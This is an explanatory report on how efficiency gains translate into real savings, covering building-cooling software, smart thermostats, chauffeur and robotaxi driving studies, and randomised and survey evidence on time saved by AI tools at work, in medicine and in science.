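An average plant would probably save more than the trial sites did, because engineers had tuned the old controller before the trial. But the savings were smaller in hot weather and at high loads, when the machines run near full capacity and the software has little room to adjust them. The trials took place as the seasons changed, so the saving over a whole summer may be lower.

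The percentages cover only the cooling plant's energy use, not that of the fans that move air through the buildings, and they leave out the engineers' time. The team had to translate the building managers' requirements into 59 limits on the system's actions and 24 on the resulting conditions, and spent considerable time correcting limits that conflicted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* counts the work as two live experiments, not as evidence of a broad and lasting rollout.

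Even so, the trial is good evidence of a gain at the machine level. It could hardly have detected rebound, because the comfort limits stayed the same and the controllers changed every day.

### Smart thermostats

At home, people who feel cold can override the software. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) tested a smart thermostat in 1,385 Californian households that had volunteered for the study. The device learned how the heating and cooling system affected indoor temperatures. Users could program a schedule, change the temperature from a phone and see how their settings compared with those of similar households.

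The researchers offered free installation to about half the households, chosen at random. The others kept their old thermostats. Technicians installed the new device in 73% of the homes that received the offer. The researchers used 18 months of meter readings, from July 2012 to December 2013, to estimate the effect on homes that got the device, adjusting for those that were offered it but did not get it.

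The table compares the results with engineering forecasts for similar Californian homes. The 95% ranges follow from the published standard errors.

| Energy | Forecast change | Measured change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | −1.3% | −0.09% | −3.9% to +3.7% |
| Natural gas | −4.0% | +1.70% | −2.2% to +5.6% |

The gas result rules out the forecast saving, but the electricity result doesn't. Brandon and colleagues write that their strictest estimate also rules out the forecast electricity saving, but the estimate's standard error is too large to support that claim.

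Manufacturers promised much larger savings. Ecobee, for example, advertised savings of up to 23% on heating and cooling compared with a home kept at a constant temperature. That baseline overstates the saving for anyone who already turned the heating down at night.

#### How people used the thermostats

Brandon and colleagues analysed almost 4 million records from 372 of the thermostats to find out why the savings failed to appear. Most people programmed a schedule on the day of installation, and their schedules were economical. The average heating setting was about 64°F (18°C), below the 68°F (20°C) that the US Department of Energy recommends.

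But people overrode their thermostat schedules 1.7 times a day on average, usually to make the home warmer in winter or cooler in summer. The phone app made this easier because they could change the temperature without getting out of bed. This resembles direct rebound, except that the thermostat reduced the effort of staying comfortable instead of the price.

Applying the rebound formula to the gas figures gives a rebound of (4.0 + 1.7) ÷ 4.0, or about 140%. But this figure combines people's response with any error in the forecast. If households with ordinary thermostats already saved more energy than the engineers assumed, the new device had less left to save than they forecast.

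Households that programmed more settings than the median used 8% less gas than the control group, and the top tenth used 19% less. Brandon and colleagues conclude that engineers' forecasts fail partly because engineers assume everyone uses the device as intended. They caution that these comparisons don't show cause and effect, because frequent programmers may differ from other people in other ways.

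In the study's data, treatment-group households without thermostat records used about 12% more gas than the control group. Some of these homes never got the device, so differences between the households probably explain part of the pattern. The overrides are therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the missing savings.

#### Studies that found savings

Manufacturers' studies often report savings of 10% or more. One by Nest compared early buyers of its thermostat with people who had joined only an energy-monitoring programme. Early buyers may already have been keener to save energy, so the comparison may exaggerate the thermostat's effect.

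Brandon and colleagues think more highly of two other studies, which accounted for this kind of self-selection and found savings of roughly 1–6%. The lower end of that range is consistent with Brandon and colleagues' own results, so smart thermostats may save a little energy on average.

The thermostats also seemed to help when the grid was under strain. On 18 days when the utility asked customers to save electricity, homes with the device used 4% less. But alerts from the state's grid operator had no clear effect. When researchers examine so many subgroups, a few positive results are likely to occur by chance.

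Newer thermostats may do better, since some use the location of people's phones to turn down the heating when everyone is out. Most households in the trial also paid the same price for electricity at all hours, which gave them no financial reason to shift their use to other times.

### Chauffeurs in place of driverless cars

In the California chauffeur experiments, the chauffeur drove the household's own car, could run errands alone, and was available 60 hours a week. Households still paid for fuel, tolls and parking, but not for the chauffeur.

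Harb, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles*, first simulated self-driving cars by giving 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area a chauffeur for a week. They compared travel that week with the weeks before and after. Total driving rose by 83%, from 3,344 miles to 6,118. Trips with only the chauffeur in the car made up 21% of the increase.

*Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment* (Harb, Malik and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger, later trial in the Sacramento region. Of the 43 households, 34 had a chauffeur for one week and nine had one for two weeks. The trial had no separate control group, so the researchers compared each household's travel with the chauffeur to its own travel in the week before, the week after and a week from a 2018 travel survey.

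Driving rose by 60% on average, and empty trips accounted for 47.5% of the increase. Most empty miles were driven to pick someone up or take the car home, often because parking in central Sacramento was scarce and expensive. Excluding empty trips, driving rose by 33%.

To keep fuel use unchanged after a 60% increase in driving, a car would have to use 38% less fuel per mile. Without the empty trips, it would have to use 25% less. This calculation leaves out journeys that the car replaced. Trips by public transport fell by 70%, and total distance by all modes rose by 44%. But carrying fewer passengers saves little fuel if the buses run anyway.

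The response varied widely between households.

| Group | Change in driving | Without empty trips |
|---|---|---|
| Older people | +121% | +101% |
| Families with children | +18% | −10% |
| Households that drove least before | +137% | +110% |
| Households that drove most before | +27% | +5% |

Some people benefited greatly from the extra travel. One participant with a disability had relied on public transport, and the chauffeur halved their one-hour commute. Several older participants could go out at night or visit places they would not have driven to themselves.

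#### Would people drive as much with a real driverless car?

The trial may overstate the increase because a chauffeur was a novelty. About a third of participants said they had moved some activities into the chauffeur week, although their total travel in the weeks before and after was not significantly different. Excluding trips that started or ended outside the Sacramento region reduced the increase in driving from 60% to 44%. Among the nine households with a chauffeur for two weeks, six drove less in the second week than in the first.

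There are also reasons to expect a larger increase. Seventy percent of participants said they would have used a real driverless car more, and some avoided trips because they didn't want to inconvenience the chauffeur. A real car would be available for more than the trial's 60 hours a week. The trial also excluded households without a car, some of which might have the most to gain.

Participants were not typical of the region. Nearly 88% had a university degree, and 67% said they couldn't wait for driverless cars to become available. The trial gives good evidence that people travel more when they don't have to drive, but 43 households are too few for a reliable estimate of how much more.

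### Records from working robotaxis

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, has to report its mileage to California's regulator. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, ‘Waymo’ Empty Miles*, used these records to study 13.8 million trips made between August 2023 and the end of 2025. At first, the cars had a passenger on board for only 36% of the miles they drove. That share rose to about 56%, then levelled off, leaving about 44% of miles empty as cars waited for bookings or drove to pick people up. In the larger chauffeur trial, only about 18% of miles were empty, probably because a private car serves one household instead of driving across the city from one customer to the next.

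Our World in Data (2025) publishes a series on robotaxi travel in California that counts only the miles passengers travel. It omits the miles the cars drive empty, so it can't show how much traffic they add.

By the latest figures, a robotaxi drives about 9 miles for every 5 miles with a passenger. If the passenger would otherwise have driven their own car the same distance, the trip adds about 4 miles of traffic. If they would have walked or taken a bus that was running anyway, it adds all 9. Streetsblog California (2026) reports that ordinary taxis spend about as much time empty, so replacing an ordinary taxi trip adds little traffic. Waymo's mileage records don't include what passengers would have done instead, so they can't show whether robotaxis have increased total driving.

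### Which responses a trial can detect

The four trials with a clear comparison differ in how much freedom they gave people to respond.

| Trial | Sample | Comparison | Duration | Result | Response it could detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 2 cooling plants | Old controller on alternate days | 3 months each | Energy −9% and −13% | Almost none |
| Brandon and colleagues | 1,385 households | Random control group | 18 months | Electricity −0.09%, gas +1.70% | Different temperatures at home |
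| Harb and colleagues, pilot | 13 people | Their own other weeks | 1 week with chauffeur | Driving +83% | More, longer and empty trips |
| Harb and colleagues, larger trial | 43 households | Their own other weeks | 1–2 weeks with chauffeur | Driving +60% | More, longer and empty trips |

These trials measure direct responses over weeks or months. A few weeks with a chauffeur is too short a time for people to move further from work, for example, though only two of the 13 people in the pilot expected driverless cars to lead people to move. The trials were also too small to affect traffic, whereas if everyone had a driverless car, congestion might discourage some of the extra trips.

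The trials also miss indirect rebound, such as the electricity used by a new laboratory that a university builds with its savings on cooling. Economy-wide rebound is harder still to detect, even in a large randomised trial. If smart thermostats reduced gas demand in millions of homes and the price of gas fell, households with and without the device would both use more gas. The difference between the two groups would hardly change, so the trial would still show the full saving.

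## Experiments on time saved at work

Claims that AI saves labour usually rest on experiments in which researchers time people doing a task with and without an AI tool. These experiments often find large savings. Trials that follow people through their ordinary work have generally found smaller savings, and in one trial, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools.

### How a task experiment produces a figure such as "40% faster"

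Researchers give all participants the same kind of task, let a randomly chosen half use AI, and compare the average times. If people take 30 minutes without AI and 18 minutes with it, the saving is 1 − 18/30, or 40%. But "40% faster" can mean either taking 40% less time per task, which is equivalent to completing 67% more tasks an hour, or completing 40% more tasks an hour, which is equivalent to taking only 29% less time per task.

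If writing reports takes four hours of a 40-hour week, spending 40% less time on each report saves 1.6 hours, or 4% of the week. Even that figure leaves out several things:

- Researchers choose a task that suits the tool, whereas workers have to find out for themselves which tasks do.
- Participants may hand in an answer without checking it, because nothing depends on whether it is right.
- The clock stops when they hand it in, so nobody counts the time needed to repair mistakes that come to light later.
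- Colleagues who have to read, review or correct the work aren't part of the experiment.
- The experiment ends before the worker decides what to do with the time saved, which could be going home early or writing another report.

### Early results on writing, customer support and programming

The best-known finding of a 40% time saving comes from Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*. They gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases, and let about half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders rated their texts higher. Sumi (2026), in *AI saves about 3% of your hours*, contrasts gains of 15%, 40% and 55% in the laboratory with the much smaller savings in whole jobs.

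Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a company that introduced an AI assistant for its customer-support staff in stages. According to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), staff with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour. That means they spent about 12% less time per issue. This measure is broader than a timed exercise because it includes the time staff spent reading and correcting the AI's suggestions. But the company didn't choose at random who got the assistant first.

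The most skilled staff gained less, and they may also use such tools less. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that the lowest-performing fifth of support agents followed the AI's suggestions 39% of the time, compared with 18% for the highest-performing fifth. A firm with mostly experienced staff is therefore likely to gain less than the average.

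The usual source on time saved in programming is *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), an experiment in which programmers built a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those with the AI assistant GitHub Copilot took 56% less time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) object in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that most software work is nothing like this task, and that the AI model's training data probably included many similar servers.

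### METR's trial with experienced developers

To time real work, Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

1. Each developer listed tasks that the project needed anyway, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI.
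2. A simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI for that task.
3. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.
4. They recorded how long the task took, including any changes that a reviewer asked for.

This design counts checking and most repairs, because the projects had strict quality standards. It leaves out the reviewers' own time.

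The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Allowing AI increased the time per task by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

Screen recordings show that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it, and they accepted less than 44% of what it produced. Becker and colleagues think AI slowed the developers down because they were too optimistic about it and already knew their projects very well, and because the models struggled with large codebases and unwritten conventions.

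The developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of predicted work when they could use AI. If the extra code was useful, some of the extra time went into making a better product. But the developers who said that AI had expanded the scope of their tasks slowed down less than the others, so the added scope probably doesn't explain the slowdown. Some also found working with AI less tiring, a benefit that isn't captured by measuring only time.

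The result applies to a small group of developers in an unusual situation, and Becker and colleagues say AI could well have saved time on new projects or unfamiliar code. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it, but the trial can't show what happens after hundreds of hours. Choosing a baseline for such experienced users would also be difficult. One of the researchers points out, in a comment quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, that heavy AI users may become worse at programming without it. That would increase the measured saving even if the AI had not improved.

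### Why the follow-up probably understates the saving

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates that AI saved 6% of the time overall, and 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to help substantially.

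The real saving was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also reduced the pay to $50 an hour, which made working without AI less attractive.

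In a made-up example, a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours by hand. AI shortens eight of them to 9 hours each and the other two to 2 hours each. All ten then take 76 hours instead of 100, a saving of 24%. If the developer keeps the two tasks that gain most out of the study, researchers measure 72 hours instead of 80, a saving of 10%.

The recorded times were also less reliable because some developers worked on a second task while an AI agent was busy with the first, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR treats its estimates as a likely lower bound on the time saved and as very weak evidence of how large the saving is. This kind of trial becomes harder to run as AI improves, because participants give up more when they agree to work without it.

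### Savings on work that people would not otherwise have done

Developers also told METR that they had started choosing different kinds of tasks to suit AI agents. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) explains how this distorts estimates of time saved. In its example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pieces of code, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for code, and the engineer writes four documents and eight pieces of code in the same day.

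- The old day's work now takes 6 hours instead of 8, so productivity rises by 33%.
- The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of 8, so productivity rises by 50%.

The increase in value lies between the two figures if the engineer knows how much AI helps and chooses tasks sensibly. The 50% is too high because the engineer would not have written the four additional pieces of code if each had still taken an hour, which suggests that each was worth less than an hour of work. The gap between the figures widens as AI improves. If a piece of code used to take five hours and now takes one, the figures are 67% and 200%, and in METR's example the value rises by 124%.

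Multiplying the time saved per task by the number of tasks people do *after* they get AI overstates the benefit. Epoch AI likewise calls its estimates of time saved in software engineering an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less software or built it differently.

In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing work worth only 1.4 to 2 times as much. Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked at the published work of two respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain, and concluded that both had overstated it.

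*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a later METR pilot, gave all participants the same task and let all of them use AI. They had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. This design removes the incentive to hold back tasks, but it only compares the two models and doesn't measure how much time either saves over working without AI.

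### Other people's time

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms to compare earlier adopters of AI coding tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. AI agents raised the amount of code by 20–30%, depending on the measure. The number of completed work items hardly changed, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

This is partly because reviews took longer, involved more comments and led to revisions more often. A task experiment measures the time the programmer saves but not the extra time the reviewer spends.

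MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a similar pattern in research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. Developers with AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but only had 50% more projects and 30% more releases. A 30% increase in finished software is still a large gain, but app downloads and user reviews did not rise. Neither study was randomised, so firms and developers that adopted AI early may have differed from the rest in other ways.

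### Email, documents and meetings

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest randomised trial of office work, which covered 7,137 employees of 66 large firms. Half of them received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and word-processing programs, for six months between 2023 and 2024. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft. They used the programs' records of what people did, so the results don't depend on people's estimates of the time they saved.

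The table shows the effect on everyone who received Copilot and an estimate of the effect on those who used it in at least half the weeks. Asterisks mark effects that are unlikely to be due to chance.

| | Average before | Everyone with access | Regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, hours a week | 11.7 | −1.3* | −3.6* |
| Email outside working hours, hours a week | 2.2 | −0.3* | −0.8* |
| Video meetings, hours a week | 5.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
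| Work in Word, hours a week | 1.6 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Time to complete a document, hours | 187 | −5 | −10 |
| Time to complete a shared document, hours | 288 | −42* | −73* |

Among everyone with access to Copilot, email time fell by about 3% of a 40-hour week. A firm that buys licences for all its staff should expect a saving closer to this than to the 3.6 hours estimated for regular users, since the average employee used Copilot in only 41% of the weeks. The estimate for regular users may also be too high, because it attributes to them any time that occasional users saved.

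Employees answered about as many emails as before, but they dealt with them in fewer, longer blocks, which gave them more uninterrupted time. Part of the measured saving may come from this change, because the researchers counted gaps of up to 15 minutes between emails as email time.

Document times run from creation to completion, so they include nights and days when nobody works on the document. Finishing a shared document three days sooner is useful, but it doesn't mean anyone spent three days less writing it. Time spent in Word did not fall, and employees didn't complete significantly more documents overall.

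People used Copilot most in meetings, but they spent no less time in them. Automatic summaries can shorten meetings or let people skip them, but they can also make meetings useful enough that people hold more of them. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report, found that meeting time rose significantly in as many firms as it fell. Dillon and colleagues think the need to coordinate is the more likely reason that meeting time didn't fall overall. People can change how they handle their own inbox, but they need their colleagues' agreement to change a meeting, and the median participant had only one close colleague with Copilot.

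The records don't show what people did with the time they saved on email. Dillon and colleagues note that their mixed results are consistent with Danish research that found no measurable effect of chatbots on earnings or working hours.

### AI-written medical notes

Doctors spend much of their day writing notes. An AI scribe records the conversation with the patient and drafts the note, which the doctor then checks. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that randomly assigned 238 doctors to use one of two scribes or to work as usual. Doctors with the Nabla scribe spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group (95% interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Those with Microsoft's DAX spent 1.7% less, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

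A 9.5% saving on a five-minute note is about half a minute. But doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, and their notes would otherwise have taken as long as the rest, Nabla shortened those notes by about a third. Doctors with either scribe also reported less burnout, but said clinically significant errors occurred "occasionally".

Other studies measure time in different ways, and their results depend heavily on the comparison.

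| Study | Comparison | Change in time spent on notes |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA, Nabla | Random control group | −9.5% |
| UCLA, DAX | Random control group | −1.7% |
| 8,581 clinicians at five US institutions | Adopters and non-adopters over time | −16 minutes per 8 hours of scheduled patient time |
| Emergency department | Visits with and without a scribe, adjusted for differences | −73 seconds per visit (−28%) |
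| 3,442 doctors | The same doctors before and after | −30 seconds per visit |
| Simulated visits | With and without a scribe | −69% |

The results for the 3,442 doctors show why a control group is needed. The review *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* reports that their average fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit. But colleagues without the scribe also improved, from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes, so only about 12 of the 30 seconds saved can be attributed to the scribe. The simulation, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, found by far the largest saving on notes, but whole visits were not significantly shorter. The emergency-department result comes from *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*.

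The 16-minute figure comes from a study by Rotenstein and colleagues, which *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* summarises. For visits of 20 to 30 minutes, the saving works out at 40 to 60 seconds each. Total time in the electronic record fell by 13.4 minutes. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that the savings were largest among clinicians who used a scribe in more than half their visits.

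This study also gives some evidence of how doctors use the time they save. Adopters saw 0.49 more patients a week, according to *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*. A doctor with 32 hours of appointments a week would save about 54 minutes in the electronic record. If a visit takes half an hour, the extra patients would take up about 15 of those minutes. Measured in working hours, this is a rebound of a little over a quarter of the time saved, but it also means that more people see a doctor.

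Evidence on after-hours work is mixed. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, clinicians at several centres spent less time on notes after hours after using a scribe for 30 days, but the study had no control group. Earlier small studies didn't reliably find such a reduction, and neither did the emergency department study. A second randomised trial, which Consultant360 describes, tracked 66 practitioners' time on notes and work outside working hours over 24 weeks. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports that scribes reduced burnout and time spent on notes.

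### How quickly the results go out of date

Most of these experiments tested tools that are now one to three years old, and AI has improved a great deal since. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The 19% slowdown in METR's first trial, which used models from early 2025, is therefore weak evidence of how AI would affect the same developers' speed today.

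The index measures how often an agent succeeds, not how much time it saves, but the two are related. Suppose a project takes 10 hours by hand, and briefing an agent and checking its work takes 2 hours. If the work isn't good enough, someone starts again from scratch. The expected time is then

2 + (1 − success rate) × 10 hours

At a success rate of 2.5%, a project takes 11.75 hours on average with the agent, 18% more than by hand. At 41.3%, it takes 7.9 hours, 21% less than by hand. The agent saves time when its success rate is higher than the time for briefing and checking divided by the time the project takes by hand, which is 20% here. A tool can therefore go from wasting time to saving it within a year, even if checking takes as long as before.

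The success rate also depends on who judges the work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

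## Payroll records and surveys of workplaces that adopted AI

Time saved on a task affects a firm's accounts only if the firm pays for fewer hours or sells more or better products with the same hours. Neither happens if employees spend the saved time on work that customers don't pay for. Payroll records and surveys show mostly small effects so far, even where employees report saving time, though some kinds of jobs have become scarcer.

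### Pay and hours in Denmark

The most detailed test comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed workers in 11 occupations that chatbots can help with, including accountants, teachers and software developers. They invited 115,000 people in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and about 25,000 from 7,000 workplaces answered each time. They linked the answers to monthly tax records of each person's pay and hours.

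Users reported saving an average of 25 minutes on days when they used a chatbot, but the typical user used one only every third or fourth day. Averaged over all their working hours, the saving was 2.8%, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. This is more than the other two figures imply, probably because frequent users also save more per day. The saving ranged from 6.8% among marketing staff whose employers encouraged chatbots to 0.6% among teachers whose schools did not. These are users' own estimates, which can be wrong, as the developers in METR's study believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

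By the survey's adoption rates, roughly 60% of workers in these occupations had used a chatbot for work, so the average time saving across all workers, including those who had not, was about 1.7%. The 11 occupations account for a fifth of the hours worked in Denmark, so the saving was about 0.3% of the country's working hours, plus whatever people in other occupations saved.

Humlum and Vestergaard estimated chatbots' effect on pay by comparing how users' and non-users' earnings changed after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots already earned about 9% more before the launch than similar non-users without such encouragement, so comparing earnings at a single date would have been misleading. The researchers found no effect on earnings or hours up to June 2024, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. They estimated that only 3–7% of workers'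 productivity gains reached their pay. For a time saving of 2.8%, that would be a pay rise of 0.1–0.2%.

The latest version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), follows the same records to December 2024. It again finds no effect, even among people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day. It uses a different comparison group and has a wider margin of error, so it rules out only effects larger than 2%. If users had cut their working time by the full 2.8%, the records would probably have shown it, but they could have missed a cut of 1% or people finishing early without telling the payroll office.

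Comparing users with non-users also can't detect a change that affects both groups equally, such as a fall in pay across a whole occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard think a large effect of this kind is unlikely. The 11 occupations' share of Danish hours and earnings stayed at about 20%, and 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

Chatbot users were, however, more likely to move into a new occupation, especially IT support and office work. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who moved than for other employed Danes. This is weak evidence of a benefit from AI, because people often change occupation to earn more, and the comparison group consists mostly of people who stayed in the same occupation.

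### Where the saved hour went

In the 2024 survey, 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other job tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Some of these tasks exist only because of AI. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of chatbots, compared with 8% at workplaces with no AI policy, tools or training.

About 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Another 26% involved fitting chatbots into the workplace, for example by writing rules for their use. Most of the rest involved producing content. Review and integration may be necessary, but an account of net benefit should count them as checking and transition costs.

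Chatbots also create extra work for some people who don't use them. About 4% of non-users reported such work, and among teachers the figure was 10%, mostly from monitoring and responding to students' use of AI. A school that counted only the hours its teachers saved on lesson planning would miss this extra work.

Humlum said in an interview quoted by Futurism that the remaining question is whether the task people move on to is productive. The researchers can't tell from the Danish data, because their figures on firms' revenue end in 2022. The data show that pay and hours stayed the same, but not whether the firms that adopted chatbots produced more.

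### Longer working days

AI may lengthen the working day. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used diaries from 2004 to 2023 in which people recorded how they spent a day. People in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure. According to Emory Business' *Artificial intelligence and the extended workday* (2025), someone who moves to a highly exposed job works 3.5 hours more a week. The lost leisure was time spent socialising, not time in front of screens, according to a University of Hong Kong summary of the study by Jiang and colleagues.

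The paper gives three explanations. When AI makes an hour of work more valuable, both employer and employee have a reason to add hours. AI also makes staff easier to monitor, so employers can reward or demand longer hours more effectively. And workers with worse alternatives are less able to refuse. Jiang and colleagues find that the effect is stronger in competitive markets, where firms or their customers often capture the gains.

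An extra 3.5 hours is almost 9% of a 40-hour week, far more than any effect of chatbots consistent with the Danish records. Both results can still be right. Diaries include work people do at home in the evening, which payroll records may miss. The diaries also cover nearly two decades of AI development, of which only about a year came after ChatGPT's launch. But exposure describes what AI could do in an occupation, and people don't move into exposed jobs at random. Someone who becomes a financial analyst may work longer for reasons unrelated to AI.

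Ranganathan and Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied how work changed at a US technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* reports that the pair were on site two days a week and conducted about forty interviews with engineers, designers and other staff. Counts writes in a university article that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more of the day, often without being asked.

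As with the smart thermostats, people did more once it took less effort. A passage quoted in Willison's *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026) describes employees reviving tasks they had long put off because AI could do them in the background. Some wrote code by hand while an AI system produced another version. Willison, a programmer, recognises the effect from his own work and finds the productivity boost exhausting.

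Ranganathan and Ye call the research "in-progress", as quoted in beSpacific's *AI Doesn't Reduce Work* (2026). The study covers one company, in an industry that adopted AI early, and has no comparison group without AI. It is good evidence of how saved time can turn into more work, but not of how often that happens elsewhere. Some of the additional work may have been worth doing.

### An older parallel in the home

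The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan described a similar outcome for household appliances in *More Work for Mother* (1983). Stoves, running water, washing machines and vacuum cleaners made particular chores much lighter, yet American housewives kept working long hours.

One reason was that the new equipment often replaced someone else's labour. An iron stove burned less wood than an open hearth, which mainly spared the men and boys who chopped it. With washing machines, many families began doing laundry at home that they had previously sent to a laundress or a commercial laundry. Standards also rose, so families changed their clothes more often and expected cleaner rooms and more varied meals. The efficient washing machines in Davis's trial led to little extra washing, but they mainly saved electricity and water rather than time.

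Time savings did eventually appear. The economist Valerie Ramey later estimated that American women aged 18–64 spent about six hours a week less on housework in 1965 than in 1900, and another 12 hours less by 2005, while men's housework increased over the century. Women also took more paid jobs during those decades, so appliances explain only part of the change. The parallel with offices is imperfect because a firm can reduce its staff when tasks take less time, an option that households relying on a housewife didn't have.

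### Time lost to poor AI output

When AI saves one worker time, it can also create work for a colleague. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) describes "workslop" as AI-generated material, such as memos and reports, that looks polished but has little substance. The coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online in August and September 2025. Around 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month. Respondents estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work content they received, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*.

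BetterUp reports that recipients spent an average of 1 hour 51 minutes dealing with each case of workslop. eWeek's *AI Tools Flood Workplaces With 'Workslop'* gives 1 hour 56 minutes. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 per employee a month and over $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These two figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received workslop, because applying it to all 10,000 employees would give $22 million a year. Averaged over all employees, the cost is about $75 per person a month.

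Respondents said that dealing with workslop took about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work without AI. If the sender spent almost no time generating it, the company's net loss is therefore about 20 minutes per case. The other hour and a half that the recipient spends is time the sender saved. Gizmodo's *Workslop* quotes the researchers as saying that workslop "transfers the effort from creator to receiver". An estimate that already counts the sender's saving must subtract the recipient's full 1 hour 51 minutes.

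A rough comparison suggests that the cost is substantial but smaller than the benefit. If an hour of work costs $50, then $75 a month is 1.5 hours, about a third of the 4.5 hours a month that Danish chatbot users said they saved. The comparison mixes two countries and relies on people's memories. The workslop figures also have no baseline for the bad reports people sent each other before AI, and recipients may be wrong about which reports a chatbot wrote. BetterUp has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells services intended to solve it.

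### More ideas than scientists can test

AI seems to save more time in science, but the saved time also creates more work at later stages. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and almost half used it every day. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

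Suppose a laboratory generates 12 hypotheses a month and has the equipment to test 10. If AI raises that to 20, the laboratory still tests 10, and the backlog grows by 10 a month instead of two. The time saved on reading papers and writing code doesn't produce more test results unless scientists can spend it on experiments or AI speeds up the experiments too. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes agents that search the literature, analyse data and write grant proposals in minutes instead of hours or days, so demand for testing may increase.

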